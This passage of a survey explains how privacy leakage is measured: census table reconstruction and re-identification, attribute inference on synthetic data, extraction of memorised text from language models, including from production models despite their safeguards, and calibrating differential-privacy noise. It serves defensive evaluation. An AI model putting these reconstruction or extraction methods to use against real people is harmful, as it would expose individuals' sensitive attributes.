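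The measured leakage also depended on the separate classifier used to check whether a reconstruction showed the right person. Two versions of the same classifier gave different rates for identical images. Once the paper had adapted the attacks and varied this classifier, leakage closely followed a model's resistance to adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool the model, with more resistant models leaking more. A developer could use this resistance as a rough warning sign without running a reconstruction attack, but it gives no upper bound on what an attacker can recover.

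## How is attribute inference tested on published statistics and synthetic data?

An attacker targeting a published table or synthetic dataset has only the released numbers or records, with no model to query. The oldest method is to reconstruct the whole dataset and then look up the target. In 2003, Dinur and Nissim proved that reconstruction works whenever a data holder answers too many questions too accurately. Golob and colleagues credit this result with motivating differential privacy (DP).

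Suppose a clinic stores one yes-or-no answer for each of n patients. For any group of patients an attacker names, the clinic reports how many said yes, with an error of at most E. The attacker looks for a list of answers that would give counts within E of every reported count.

Some patients may have said yes but be marked as no on this list. For this group, the true count of yes answers and the list's count differ by the size of the group. Both counts are within E of the count the clinic reported, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, at most 2E patients are wrongly marked as yes, so the list is wrong about at most 4E patients in total. With 100 patients and an error of at most 2, the attacker gets at least 92 answers right.

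This attack needs a report on every possible group, and 100 patients can form about 10³⁰ groups. Dinur and Nissim also gave a practical version that needs only about n(log n)² randomly chosen groups for n patients. It recovers nearly all the answers if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for a clinic with 10,000 patients.

Both versions assume that the attacker can ask about named people. Published tables instead describe groups of people who share attributes, such as women aged 30 to 34 in one district. An attacker can still search for a set of records that would produce the same tables.

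### A block of three people

Suppose a health agency publishes these figures for a city block, with ages in whole years.

| Group | Number of people | Mean age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All residents | 3 | 44 |
| Women | 2 | 30 |
| People with diabetes | 2 | 54 |

The three ages add up to 132 and the women's ages to 60, so the man is 72. The two people with diabetes have a combined age of 108. They can't both be women, so they are the man and a woman aged 36. The other woman is 24 and doesn't have diabetes.

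Only one set of records fits the table, so anyone who knows that a 36-year-old woman lives on the block can infer that she has diabetes. Without the last row, the women could have any of 31 pairs of ages, and the table would reveal nothing about diabetes. Each extra statistic rules out some of the remaining possibilities.

### Reconstructing the 2010 US census

In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), many of whom worked at the Census Bureau, applied the same reasoning to the whole country. The Bureau released the first results in 2019, and the final paper appeared in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in 2025.

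The 2010 census counted 308.7 million people in 6.2 million inhabited blocks, the smallest areas the Census Bureau uses. To protect privacy, the Bureau swapped the locations of some households before it made the tables. It still considered the swapped records confidential and released only a 10% sample of them, which identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. But it also published tables for individual blocks, some with a single resident, because it assumed that totals were safer than records.

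Abowd and colleagues used 34 sets of these tables, which count people by sex, age, race and ethnicity. The attack works as follows.

1. List every possible kind of record in a block, and treat the number of residents with that record as an unknown whole number.
2. Write each published count as a sum of these unknowns.
3. Use a standard solver to find whole numbers that satisfy all the equations.

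The tables give the exact number of men and women in each of 38 age groups in every block. A reconstruction can therefore be wrong only about race, ethnicity or the exact age within a group.

To find out how often the reconstruction could be wrong, Abowd and colleagues had the solver look for two sets of records that both fit the tables but differed as much as possible. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one set of records fit the tables when ages were grouped. Across the whole country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could be wrong about race or ethnicity. An attacker can do the same calculation, because it uses only public data. When the solver used two fewer sets of tables, only 83 million people lived in blocks with a single solution.

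The reconstructed records have no names, so Abowd and colleagues linked them by block, sex and age to two files that an attacker might have. The first file combined data that four companies sold around 2010. The second held the names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census, to represent an attacker with very accurate information. They counted a re-identification as confirmed if the race and ethnicity in the reconstructed record matched the person's confidential census response.

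With the commercial file, the attack linked 166 million people, and the census responses confirmed 68 million of these links. With the more accurate file, it linked 268 million, and the responses confirmed 209 million. The table compares these confirmation rates with the rates an attacker would get by taking race and ethnicity from other sources.

| Source of race and ethnicity | Links confirmed, commercial file | Links confirmed, accurate file |
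| --- | --- | --- |
| Reconstructed records | 41.2% | 77.9% |
| Most common combination in the block | 45.9% | 76.6% |
| Random guess, weighted by the block's population | 39.9% | 66.3% |
| The confidential swapped records | 48.5% | 85.3% |

The rates for the commercial file are low mainly because only 37% of its entries agreed with a census record on person, block, sex and age group. Even an attacker who matched the file to the confidential records themselves would have been right less than half the time.

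### Was the attack better than guessing?

As the table shows, an attacker with the commercial file would have done better to ignore the reconstruction and guess the most common race and ethnicity in the block. Critics had made a similar point in 2022 about the Bureau's earlier results. Ruggles and Van Riper compared the experiment to a clinical trial without a control group. They simulated a control by filling imaginary blocks with people of random age and sex. They assumed that a guess at race and ethnicity would be right 78% of the time, the average share of people who belong to their block's majority. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022), Francis reports that 41% of the simulated records matched on every attribute, against 45% for the Bureau's attack.

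Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, each assigning different identities to the records. The Bureau based its claim of 179 million re-identifications on just one of them. Ruggles adds that an investigator who discovered that most of the reconstructed data were wrong would give up.

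The Bureau's side replied to each argument. Jarmin and colleagues say the 57% "reidentification rate" that Ruggles and Van Riper had also calculated is the probability that a random block contains somebody of a given age and sex, such as a 50-year-old woman. Abowd and colleagues add that a fair comparison must match each record only once, because otherwise one common kind of record can account for many matches.

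The search for alternative solutions largely answers Muralidhar's objection that more than one reconstruction can fit the same published statistics. In 70% of blocks there is only one reconstruction, unless the attacker needs exact ages. The objection still partly applies to the other blocks, because up to 62 million records could have the wrong race or ethnicity.

The reply to the guessing argument concerns people who differ from their neighbours. Suppose nine residents of a block are White and the tenth is Asian. Guessing "White" for everyone is right for 90% of the residents but wrong for the tenth. If the Bureau had left that person out of the tables, the tables would have shown only White residents. A correct inference about this person must therefore come from their own census response.

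Abowd and colleagues found 3.4 million people whose race and ethnicity differed from their block's majority, who were the only resident of their sex and age group in the block, and whose block had only one possible reconstruction. An attacker who knew their address, sex and age could infer their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, whereas guessing the majority would always be wrong.

For most people, the reconstruction revealed little that an attacker couldn't guess from the block's majority, so the national totals were poor evidence of harm. But the tables did expose about 1% of the population whom the majority guess would have missed. The experiment probably also understates what a full attack could do. Abowd and colleagues note that other census tables describe households, which could reveal that a couple was in a same-sex marriage or that a child was adopted.

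### Inferring one attribute from a few statistics

The census attack used billions of statistics. Many organisations publish far fewer, and then many different sets of records fit the tables. An attacker may still learn one fact about one person if that fact is the same in all or most of the possible reconstructions.

Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2026), in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics*, built DeSIA, an attack on a small, fixed set of published aggregate statistics. The attacker knows everything about the target except one sensitive attribute, and knows that nobody else in the data has the same combination of known attributes. The attacker also has records of similar people.

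1. Find a set of records that fits the published statistics and includes the target, and note the target's sensitive value in it.
2. Forbid that value and search again. If no set of records fits, the value must be correct.
3. Otherwise, create 20,000 artificial datasets from the similar people and the target, assigning the sensitive values at random. Calculate the same statistics for each.
4. Train a classifier to predict the target's value from the statistics, and apply it to the published ones.

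In the block of three people, the second step proves that the 36-year-old woman has diabetes, because no set of records fits the statistics if she doesn't. The last two steps handle less certain cases. Suppose everyone's value is a coin flip and the only relevant statistic is that six of the ten people in Ines's age group have the attribute. This doesn't prove whether Ines has it, but the probability that she does is 60%.

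Mao and colleagues tested DeSIA on census records that the Bureau had released in privacy-protected form. They took ten blocks with just over 4,540 people each, used a random tenth of each block as the private dataset, and gave the attacker the rest. The attacker also saw one exact count for every four people and had to infer the sensitive attribute, which was whether a person was Hispanic.

Before calculating the counts, the researchers replaced each person's answer with the result of a coin flip. An attacker therefore couldn't use imputation, and any success above 50% had to come from the published counts. With the real answers, a simple imputation attack was almost always right, even without access to the statistics.

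They compared DeSIA with the Census Bureau's method and with RAP, an attack that adjusts a synthetic dataset until its statistics are close to the published ones. Each of these attacks produced 100 reconstructions and predicted the target's value by a vote among them. The AUC in the table is the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random Hispanic person than to a random non-Hispanic person, so random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

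| Attack | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| DeSIA | 0.75 |
| DeSIA, without real records of similar people | 0.72 |
| RAP, starting from records of similar people | 0.64 |
| Census Bureau's method | 0.63 |
| RAP, starting from random records | 0.59 |

The gap was wider for the most exposed people. At a threshold where DeSIA wrongly flagged one in 1,000 non-Hispanic people, it correctly flagged 14% of Hispanic people. The other attacks correctly flagged almost none of them at that threshold. An organisation that tested its tables only with reconstruction attacks could therefore have missed the people at greatest risk.

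Removing DeSIA's classifier lowered its AUC to 0.63. Also removing the check for a second possible value lowered it to 0.59, and the attack no longer identified anyone reliably. Adding Laplace noise to the counts weakened DeSIA gradually, but the Census Bureau's method soon did no better than guessing, because noisy counts can contradict each other and leave the solver with no solution.

The coin flips isolate what the counts reveal about individuals, but they remove every real pattern from the data, so the test can't show whether attackers learn something new about the population from a release. Mao and colleagues also warn that a release with a lower score in their test could still be riskier in practice, depending on what the attacker knows.

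### Synthetic data

A synthetic dataset looks like a table of real records, so an attacker can use it as training data. For example, the attacker can train a classifier on the synthetic records to predict diagnosis from age, district and smoking, then enter Ines's details. Golob and colleagues tested fourteen attacks, most of which build on this idea, on five datasets.

The study compared thirteen ways of producing a data release. Two edit real records. Cell suppression deletes the records of people with rare combinations of attributes and publishes the rest unchanged, while rank swapping exchanges values between records. The other eleven generate artificial records, six of them with differential privacy.

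The score gives more credit for correctly guessing rare values. If 90% of people have one value and 10% another, always guessing the common one scores 50, the same as if the two were equally frequent. The table shows average scores on Adult, a US census dataset, for an attacker who knew six demographic facts about each target. Always guessing the most common value scores about 10 on this dataset. MST is a private generator that fits a statistical model to noisy counts, and TabDDPM is a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators.

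| Release | Random forest | CoBP-RA, the strongest attack on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cell suppression | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| TabDDPM | 38.9 | 40.4 |
| Synthpop, a statistical generator without DP | 28.8 | 30.7 |
| MST, ε = 1000 | 25.4 | 26.1 |
| MST, ε = 10 | 24.1 | 25.7 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 22.1 | 23.5 |
| MST, ε = 0.1 | 16.0 | 16.1 |

Scores depended far more on the release than on the attack. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, scored between 16 and 52 across releases. CoBP-RA adjusts the forest's predictions so that the guessed attributes fit together, but this added less than two points on average.

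A developer can't judge the risk by how realistic the synthetic data look. At ε = 1000, PrivBayes, another private generator, reproduced each column's distribution about as well as a second sample of real people would, but it was safer than three generators that reproduced the columns much less accurately.

### How much does differential privacy help?

The first version of the study, from June 2026, covered nine kinds of release and concluded that DP protects mainly at an ε of about 1 or below. The revised version added four private generators and raised that threshold to about 10. On the Adult data, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the attacks' average score by 6 to 11 points, depending on the generator. Raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by −0.9 to 3.4 points.

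Golob and colleagues explain that these generators reproduce only some of the relationships in the data, such as those between pairs of columns. Once ε is large enough for the generator to capture those relationships accurately, raising it further gives the attacker little more information. The plateau therefore depends on the generators they tested, and a generator that reproduced finer detail might keep leaking more as ε rose.

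The plateau also describes only known attacks. At ε = 1,000, the formal guarantee permits almost complete disclosure, so a better attack could reveal much more. Golob and colleagues note that in earlier work, membership attacks on MST kept improving as ε rose to that value.

### Memorised records and population patterns

Golob and colleagues tested whether an attack exploits memorised records by running it both on people whose records went into the release and on people from the same population whose records did not. The difference between the two scores estimates how much participation adds to a person's risk, and it resembles Yeom and colleagues' main definition of advantage.

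The table gives results for releases made from 1,000 Adult records. The attacker knew everything about a person except whether their income was high or low, so guessing scores 50.

| Release | People in the data | People outside it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cell suppression | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Rank swapping | 81.4 | 68.3 | 13.1 |
| Synthpop | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
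| MST, ε = 1000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |

The eightfold difference in memorisation mentioned earlier is between TabDDPM and Synthpop. TabDDPM memorised about as much as rank swapping, even though TabDDPM's output is entirely artificial and rank swapping publishes real values.

Only the first three differences in the table are statistically distinguishable from zero. MST shows almost no memorisation even at ε = 1,000, where DP guarantees very little. In this test, the lower scores at ε = 1 therefore came mostly from losing the relationship between income and the other attributes. This loss protects people from inference but makes the data less useful for studying income.

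More data can raise or lower the risk. On diabetes records, going from 1,000 to 100,000 people raised the random forest's score against cell suppression from 59 to 87, because fewer people had combinations of values rare enough to delete. Against TabDDPM, the score fell from 75 to 48, which Golob and colleagues attribute to the model memorising less of each record.

### Noisy counts with a known prior

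The difference between the two groups doesn't show how close an attack comes to the limit that DP sets. To measure that, a tester needs to know the exact prior, which is rarely possible with real data. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* solves this by fitting a statistical model to real data and drawing 100 artificial people from it. The model is then the true prior, and the attacker can use it.

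The experiment released noisy counts for combinations of three attributes, such as the number of people who are 40, unemployed and unmarried. Many synthetic data generators start from counts like these. The attacker knew every column except one and tried to fill in that column for all 100 people. With 16 columns, 105 of the 560 possible three-column tables include the unknown column, so the privacy guarantee has to cover 105 noisy tables together.

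The attack was a modified version of RAP. It fixed the known columns, filled the missing one with guesses from the prior, and adjusted those guesses until the table's counts were close to the noisy ones.

The 65% success rate mentioned earlier, for inferring the sex of US survey respondents, comes from this experiment at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ under the replace-one relation. Guessing from the prior alone was right 56% of the time, so the release added nine percentage points. Any attack has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the theoretical limit of 84%. For most other columns, the limit was above 80% because the values were already easy to guess.

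Without noise, the same attack recovered entire columns. Its weaker results on noisy counts may therefore mean that it handles noise badly, and a better attack might come closer to the limit. At ε = 3, it did no better than the prior once the target exceeded five columns at a time.

### How to set up a test

Suppose a clinic with 10,000 patients wants to test a synthetic dataset before publishing it. The clinic first sets aside 2,000 patients at random and generates the data from the records of the other 8,000. It then runs each attack on the 2,000 held-out patients and on 2,000 of the 8,000. Any difference beyond chance in an attack's success between the two groups comes from using the second group's records to generate the data.

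A census is supposed to include everyone, so it has no held-out people to compare against. The ideal comparison would remove one person, produce all the tables again and repeat the attack, but Abowd and colleagues found this computationally infeasible, so they used guesses based on each person's neighbours instead.

The clinic also needs an imputation attack for comparison, trained on data such as a public health survey. If the synthetic data allow better guesses about held-out patients than the survey does, the attacker has learned something about the population from the release.

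Which facts the attacker knows about each target can matter more than how many. On the Adult data, a random forest scored 27.8 when given six facts that included employment and working hours, and 24.2 when given six demographic facts. Increasing the number of known facts from six to ten added only 2.7 points. On the diabetes data, demographic facts were more useful. The clinic should therefore test several realistic combinations of known facts.

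Averages can hide the people at greatest risk. Golob and colleagues found that TabDDPM mainly exposed people with unusual characteristics, while cell suppression mainly exposed the majority. The clinic should report results separately for small groups, and choose those groups before it sees which attacks succeed, because selecting only the patients whose attributes were guessed correctly would make any attack look perfect. The clinic should also run membership attacks, since membership and attribute inference attacks gave conflicting signals for about a third of people.

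Even with 2,000 patients per group, the difference in attack accuracy can be measured only roughly. If an attack is right about 70% of the time in both groups, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about ±2.8 percentage points, so the test would probably miss a real difference of one point. Estimates at very low false positive rates are even less certain, because a rate of 0.1% among 2,000 patients without a condition means only two false positives.

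These intervals also treat guesses as independent, although all the guesses about one release depend on the same random noise and generated records. The clinic should repeat the whole procedure with different patients held out and calculate the interval from the variation between runs. Golob and colleagues averaged their scores over five training samples. In their memorisation test, the ARF generator had a difference of 2.3 points between people inside and outside the data, but the results varied too much to rule out chance.

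## How are these leaks measured in language models?

Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a language model on its doctors' letters, one of which gives Ines's nine-digit patient number and her diagnosis. In an extraction attack, an attacker can prompt the model with the opening of the letter and see whether it writes the rest.

A letter isn't divided into columns, so a tester has to decide how much of it the model must reproduce, and how exactly, to count as a leak. If the diagnosis also appears in a referral or an insurance form, deleting the letter from the training data would not remove the diagnosis. Any good model can also complete predictable text, such as a polite closing line, whether or not it has seen the letter.

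### From exact matches to probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position it gives every possible token a probability. In the standard test, called discoverable extraction, testers prompt the model with the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. They usually take the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, so the result for each passage is a yes or a no.

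*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) showed how this test can miss a leak. On one training passage, greedy decoding with the open model Pythia 12B got the first 36 tokens right, then picked a token that was slightly more likely than the correct one, and the text diverged from the original. When the model instead sampled among the most likely tokens, it produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time, so an attacker would need about six attempts on average.

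They therefore measure the chance that a passage appears at least once in n samples. If each sample reproduces it with probability p, this chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

An attacker who can check guesses, as with a credit card number, needs only one sample that reproduces the target passage. If each sample has a probability p = 1% of doing so, the chance of at least one success in 100 samples is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Reaching 95% takes 299 samples. Testers can calculate p without drawing samples by running the model over the text once and multiplying the probabilities of the passage's tokens.

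Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of 10,000 Enron email examples from Pythia 2.8B, but an attacker who drew enough samples could have extracted 9.04%. For the 12B model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The greedy rate can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. With fewer than about 170 samples per passage, the share of passages that the 2.8B model had at least a 99.9% chance of reproducing stayed below the greedy rate.

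A near match can do as much harm as an exact one. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) counts a continuation as a match if a few token insertions, deletions or substitutions would turn it into the original. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the older model Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact text. Also counting two near matches raised the chance of a match to 35.8%.

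There are more than 10¹² ways to change up to two of 50 tokens, so nobody can add up the probabilities of every near match. Their method searches for the most likely continuations and adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough. This gives a lower bound on the total probability, using about as much compute as 20 samples. They count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.1%, a kind of threshold that *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) had applied to books. For OLMo 2 32B, 2.57% of Wikipedia passages were extractable near-verbatim, compared with 1.42% verbatim.

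### Extraction in the terms of reconstruction robustness

In an extraction test, the target is the rest of the passage and the prompt is auxiliary information. The prior is therefore the distribution of possible continuations, given the prompt and everything else the attacker knows. The table gives the other terms of reconstruction robustness (ReRo).

| Measure | Error function | Baseline κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
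| Exact match, one sample | 0 if every token matches, otherwise 1 | Prior probability of the likeliest continuation |
| Near match, one sample | Number of token edits, with η = 5 for example | Highest prior probability of landing within η edits with one fixed guess |
| Exact match within n samples | 0 if any of the n guesses matches, otherwise 1 | Total prior probability of the n likeliest continuations |

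As with images, a measured extraction rate comes from one attack, so a low rate doesn't show that γ is low.

Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that the bound 1 − f(κ) on an attacker's chance of success also holds when the attacker can send any number of prompts but submit only m guesses. Here κ is the total prior probability of the m likeliest secrets, and f describes the training procedure under the add-or-remove relation. If every nine-digit patient number is equally likely, 100 guesses at Ines's number give κ = 10⁻⁷. Pure differential privacy (DP) with ε = 10 then limits the attacker's chance of success to 0.22%.

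This κ is for an attacker who has read all the other training documents. If the insurance form also gives Ines's diagnosis, κ for the diagnosis in the letter is close to 1, and the bound allows the attacker to succeed every time. A guarantee for the letter alone can't protect a fact that the model could also learn from the form.

### Telling memorisation from good prediction

Nobody knows the true prior for ordinary text, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, estimate the baseline by running the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen. This is necessary because a model can reproduce text without having memorized it. In the extreme case, where the prompt contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it, a capable model will do so almost perfectly whether or not it was trained on the passage.

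One study tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, estimated from the newer passages, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent extraction could have been ordinary prediction. With 50 tokens, the match rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%.

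The first rate minus the second has the same form as Yeom and colleagues' main definition of advantage. To compare the two lengths fairly, Cooper and colleagues scored passages by probability and set each threshold so that only about 0.1% of new passages would exceed it. The difference was then 2.64 percentage points for 50-token passages and 1.06 for ten-token passages. The longer passages gave stronger evidence of memorisation, even though the model reproduced fewer of them.

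They also compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. The model gave 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* a higher probability than any original passage in the later book. Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage just above that threshold had a probability of about 10⁻²¹, so an attacker drawing a thousand samples a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing it. Within 100,000 samples, the attacker could expect to extract 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% if near matches count.

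The 68.5% figure is evidence of what the model retained. The smaller figures are closer to what ReRo measures, but they depend on the attack. A search for likely continuations can sometimes find a passage with much less computation than random sampling.

Commercial models have safeguards against reproducing training text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still extracted book text from four models in use in 2025. They recovered nearly complete books from one model, but 10% of a book or less in most of their experiments.

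### Passwords and names in a privately fine-tuned model

Leaks of text from books are easy to test for because anyone can check the output against the original. To test for leaks of personal secrets, testers usually plant artificial secrets, known as canaries, in the training data. *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* describes an experiment with 100 canaries and GPT-2, a small, older model, using DP-SGD at ε = 1, 10 and 100 with δ = 10⁻⁵ under the replace-one relation.

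The canaries followed one of three priors:

- Random numbers, where every value was equally likely.
- Numerical passwords, where a few values were far more popular than the rest.
- Names in the Enron emails, where a pretrained GPT-2 estimated how well each candidate name fitted the surrounding text.

Each canary consisted of an identifying token and a secret token, both added to the vocabulary. The researchers scaled each prior down to ten possible secrets per canary. The attacker knew the prior, prompted the final model with the identifying token, and combined the model's probabilities with the prior to guess the secret.

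They compared this attack with their multi-target bound and with an idealised attack, in which the attacker saw the secrets directly, with normally distributed noise added, and made the best possible guess. For random secrets, the idealised attacker's success nearly matched the bound. For passwords and names there was a gap, so the bound could probably be tighter for skewed priors.

The real attack came close to the idealised one at ε = 1 and ε = 100 but fell well short at ε = 10, especially for passwords and names. One likely reason is that the attacker saw only the final model, while the bound covers every noisy update during training. The result at ε = 10 doesn't show whether a better attack on the final model exists. The new tokens make these canaries easier to recover than secrets in ordinary text.

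The paper calculates separate bounds for the original, full-sized priors. At ε = 1, an attacker can close at most 24% of the gap between the baseline and certainty for the most popular nine-digit password, but far less than 5% for a typical one. At ε = 10, the bound allows almost certain success for the most popular password or the most likely name. To keep an attacker from closing 5% of the gap for the most likely name, ε must be at most 2.37.

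These figures depend heavily on the assumed prior. They imply that about 18% of people with a nine-digit password choose the most popular one. If the true share were smaller, the same ε would protect that password better.

### Models trained with differential privacy from the start

Fine-tuning with DP protects only the fine-tuning data. If the original model had memorised Ines's details from a web page, fine-tuning it with DP on the clinic's letters would not remove those details.

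In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained entirely with DP. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. The privacy unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, and neighbouring datasets differ by replacing one sequence with a blank. Google tested the model for exact and approximate memorisation of about a million training passages and found none, whereas every earlier Gemma model without DP had memorised a detectable share.

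A sequence doesn't necessarily correspond to one document or one person. To train efficiently, Google packed short documents together and split long ones across sequences. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit.

The limit on leakage therefore weakens as a secret recurs. Suppose the training data contain Ines's nine-digit patient number, and an attacker has one guess. Applying the guarantee once for each sequence that contains the number gives these limits:

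| Sequences containing the number | Combined ε | Limit on the attacker's success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | About 1 in 130 million |
| 7 | 14 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 20 | 49% |
| 11 | 22 | None |

These limits use only the reported ε and δ. The full trade-off curve would probably give much lower limits, since the noise is normally distributed.

If the privacy unit were a document, copying or splitting a document would not weaken the guarantee, but the referral and the insurance form would still count as separate units. Protecting Ines as a person would require grouping every document that mentions her, including those written by other people. A clinic with patient numbers may be able to do this, but it is hardly feasible for text collected from the web.

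In practice, repeated facts may be much better protected than the guarantee implies. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without DP, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. With DP at ε = 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass. But the experiment was small, and a model trained on far more data with larger batches might learn facts that this one missed.

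The same effect makes private models less useful because they also fail to learn public facts. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, compared with 40% for a similar-sized Gemma model trained without DP. Ramesh and colleagues found that VaultGemma also made more false statements. When the models wrote articles on scientific topics, the sources supported about 40% of VaultGemma's claims and 50% of the other model's.

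### Inferring personal facts from what someone writes

A language model can also reveal facts about people who are not in its training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an online comment about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and a mall that was crowded before Maghrib, the sunset prayer. The commenter also remembers coming home from school in 2010 and watching the Asian Games. An attacker can infer from these clues that the commenter lives in Doha and is about 28 to 33 years old.

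Researchers were inferring personal traits from writing long before large language models existed. Staab and colleagues applied these models to the task in 2023. *Position* (2025) summarises their work as showing that a model can infer someone's location, occupation or ethnicity from ordinary conversation that contains no direct identifiers. An attacker no longer has to build a classifier for each attribute, so profiling many people is now practical.

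*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) uses a test in which the model reads one person's Reddit comments and makes three guesses about an attribute. The random-guessing baseline has to allow for all three guesses. With seven equally likely age groups, one random guess is right 14% of the time, but three different guesses include the right answer 43% of the time.

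Newer tests restrict the attacker in other ways. *GraphProfiler* (2026) tells the model not to rely on stereotypes and lets it answer "Unknown" when the texts don't support an inference. *InferPriv* (2026) gives the model a single outgoing message and no list of possible answers. The model has to name the underlying private fact, so it gets no credit for noticing that the writer asked for a particular meal.

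Recent results show that a person's age can be inferred without reading anything they wrote. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro inferred people's age brackets from the advertisements they had seen. It was right 41% of the time, compared with 21% for always guessing the most common bracket. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) tested an attacker who saw only numbers from a model's internal state after the model had processed someone's comments. The attacker's age estimates were off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median. The 300 commenters were synthetic, so the errors could be larger or smaller for real people. *Beyond PII* (2025) notes a shortage of real-world datasets for such research.

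Training with DP gives no protection here, as with the health app that recommends insulin, because the writer in Doha may have no record in the training data. The clues come from the comment, and the model supplies general knowledge about places and events. The reconstruction advantage (RAD) would therefore be close to zero even if the guess were always right.

Any protection has to act on the text or on what the model does with it. *Beyond PII* describes browser extensions that highlight personal details so users can remove them before sending a message. Such a tool would also have to recognise indirect clues, such as those in the comment from Doha, which contains no name, address or age.

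## How are the measures used to set noise, audit systems and judge anonymity?

A developer who trains a model with differential privacy (DP) must decide how much noise to add. Many start by picking a value of ε, but Kulynych and colleagues note that there are few established guidelines for this and that the rules of thumb contradict each other. Keeping ε below 10 is common in deep learning, although an ε near 10 gives almost no guarantee against someone inferring a yes-or-no attribute. Developers can instead decide how much risk of harm is acceptable and calculate the noise from that, which researchers call calibrating to risk.

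### From a tolerable risk to an amount of noise

For the clinic, calibration would go as follows.

1. State the harm. An attacker names Ines's exact diagnosis code, knowing nothing else about her.
2. Estimate the baseline. With ten equally likely codes, κ is 0.1.
3. Choose a tolerable gain. Suppose the clinic accepts a reconstruction advantage (RAD) of at most 0.1.
4. Invert the bound, to find the least noise that keeps the gain below this limit.

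Guerra-Balboa and colleagues work through the last step for DP-SGD with these numbers, 100 training steps and the full dataset at every step. Such a run satisfies Gaussian DP with μ = √100/σ. For m equally likely candidates and exact matching, their bound under the replace-one relation is

RAD ≤ (1 − 1/m) · max over α ≤ 1/(m − 1) of (1 − f(α) − α).

The factor 1 − 1/m is the chance that the stand-in record differs from Ines's. When it differs, a guess based on the stand-in matches her code at most one time in nine, so α is at most 1/9.

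At this noise level the gap between true and false positives is still widening at α = 1/9, so the maximum lies there. The gain stays below 0.1 if a membership test with a false positive rate of 1/9 has a true positive rate of at most 2/9. For normal noise this means

μ ≤ Φ⁻¹(8/9) − Φ⁻¹(7/9) ≈ 1.22 − 0.76 ≈ 0.46,

and σ must be at least 10/0.456, or about 22.

Replacing a record can change the sum of the clipped gradients by as much as 2C, where C is the clipping threshold. Each step therefore has μ = 1/σ under replace-one only if σ is measured in multiples of 2C. A developer whose software measures σ in multiples of C has to enter 44.

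The same tolerance leads to very different amounts of noise for other harms. The table applies Guerra-Balboa and colleagues' bounds to the same 100 steps, with the gain limited to 0.1 and σ given in multiples of 2C.

| What the attacker wants | What the attacker already knows | Noise needed, σ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A four-digit number plate | Nothing about the target | 4.1 |
| One of ten diagnosis codes | Nothing about the target | 22 |
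| One of ten diagnosis codes | Possibly anything about the target | 36 |
| Whether the record was used | The whole record | 40 |

The first row shows why a developer shouldn't reuse one secret's tolerance for another. A gain of 0.1 doubles the chance of guessing a diagnosis but multiplies the chance of guessing a plate by about a thousand. At σ = 4.1, a membership test could have a true positive rate 78 percentage points above its false positive rate. If both membership and diagnosis are sensitive, as they are at the clinic, the noise has to satisfy the stricter of the two requirements.

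A developer who can't say what attackers know should use the third row, with the worst-case prior if the real one is also unknown.

### How much noise does a better measure save?

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues argue that calibrating to RAD requires much less noise than calibrating to reconstruction robustness (ReRo). They compare the two for Laplace noise and ten candidates, setting both measures to the same value. But a ReRo limit of 0.2 allows the attacker to succeed 20% of the time, while a RAD limit of 0.2 allows 30% when κ is 0.1, so part of the reduction in noise comes from accepting more risk.

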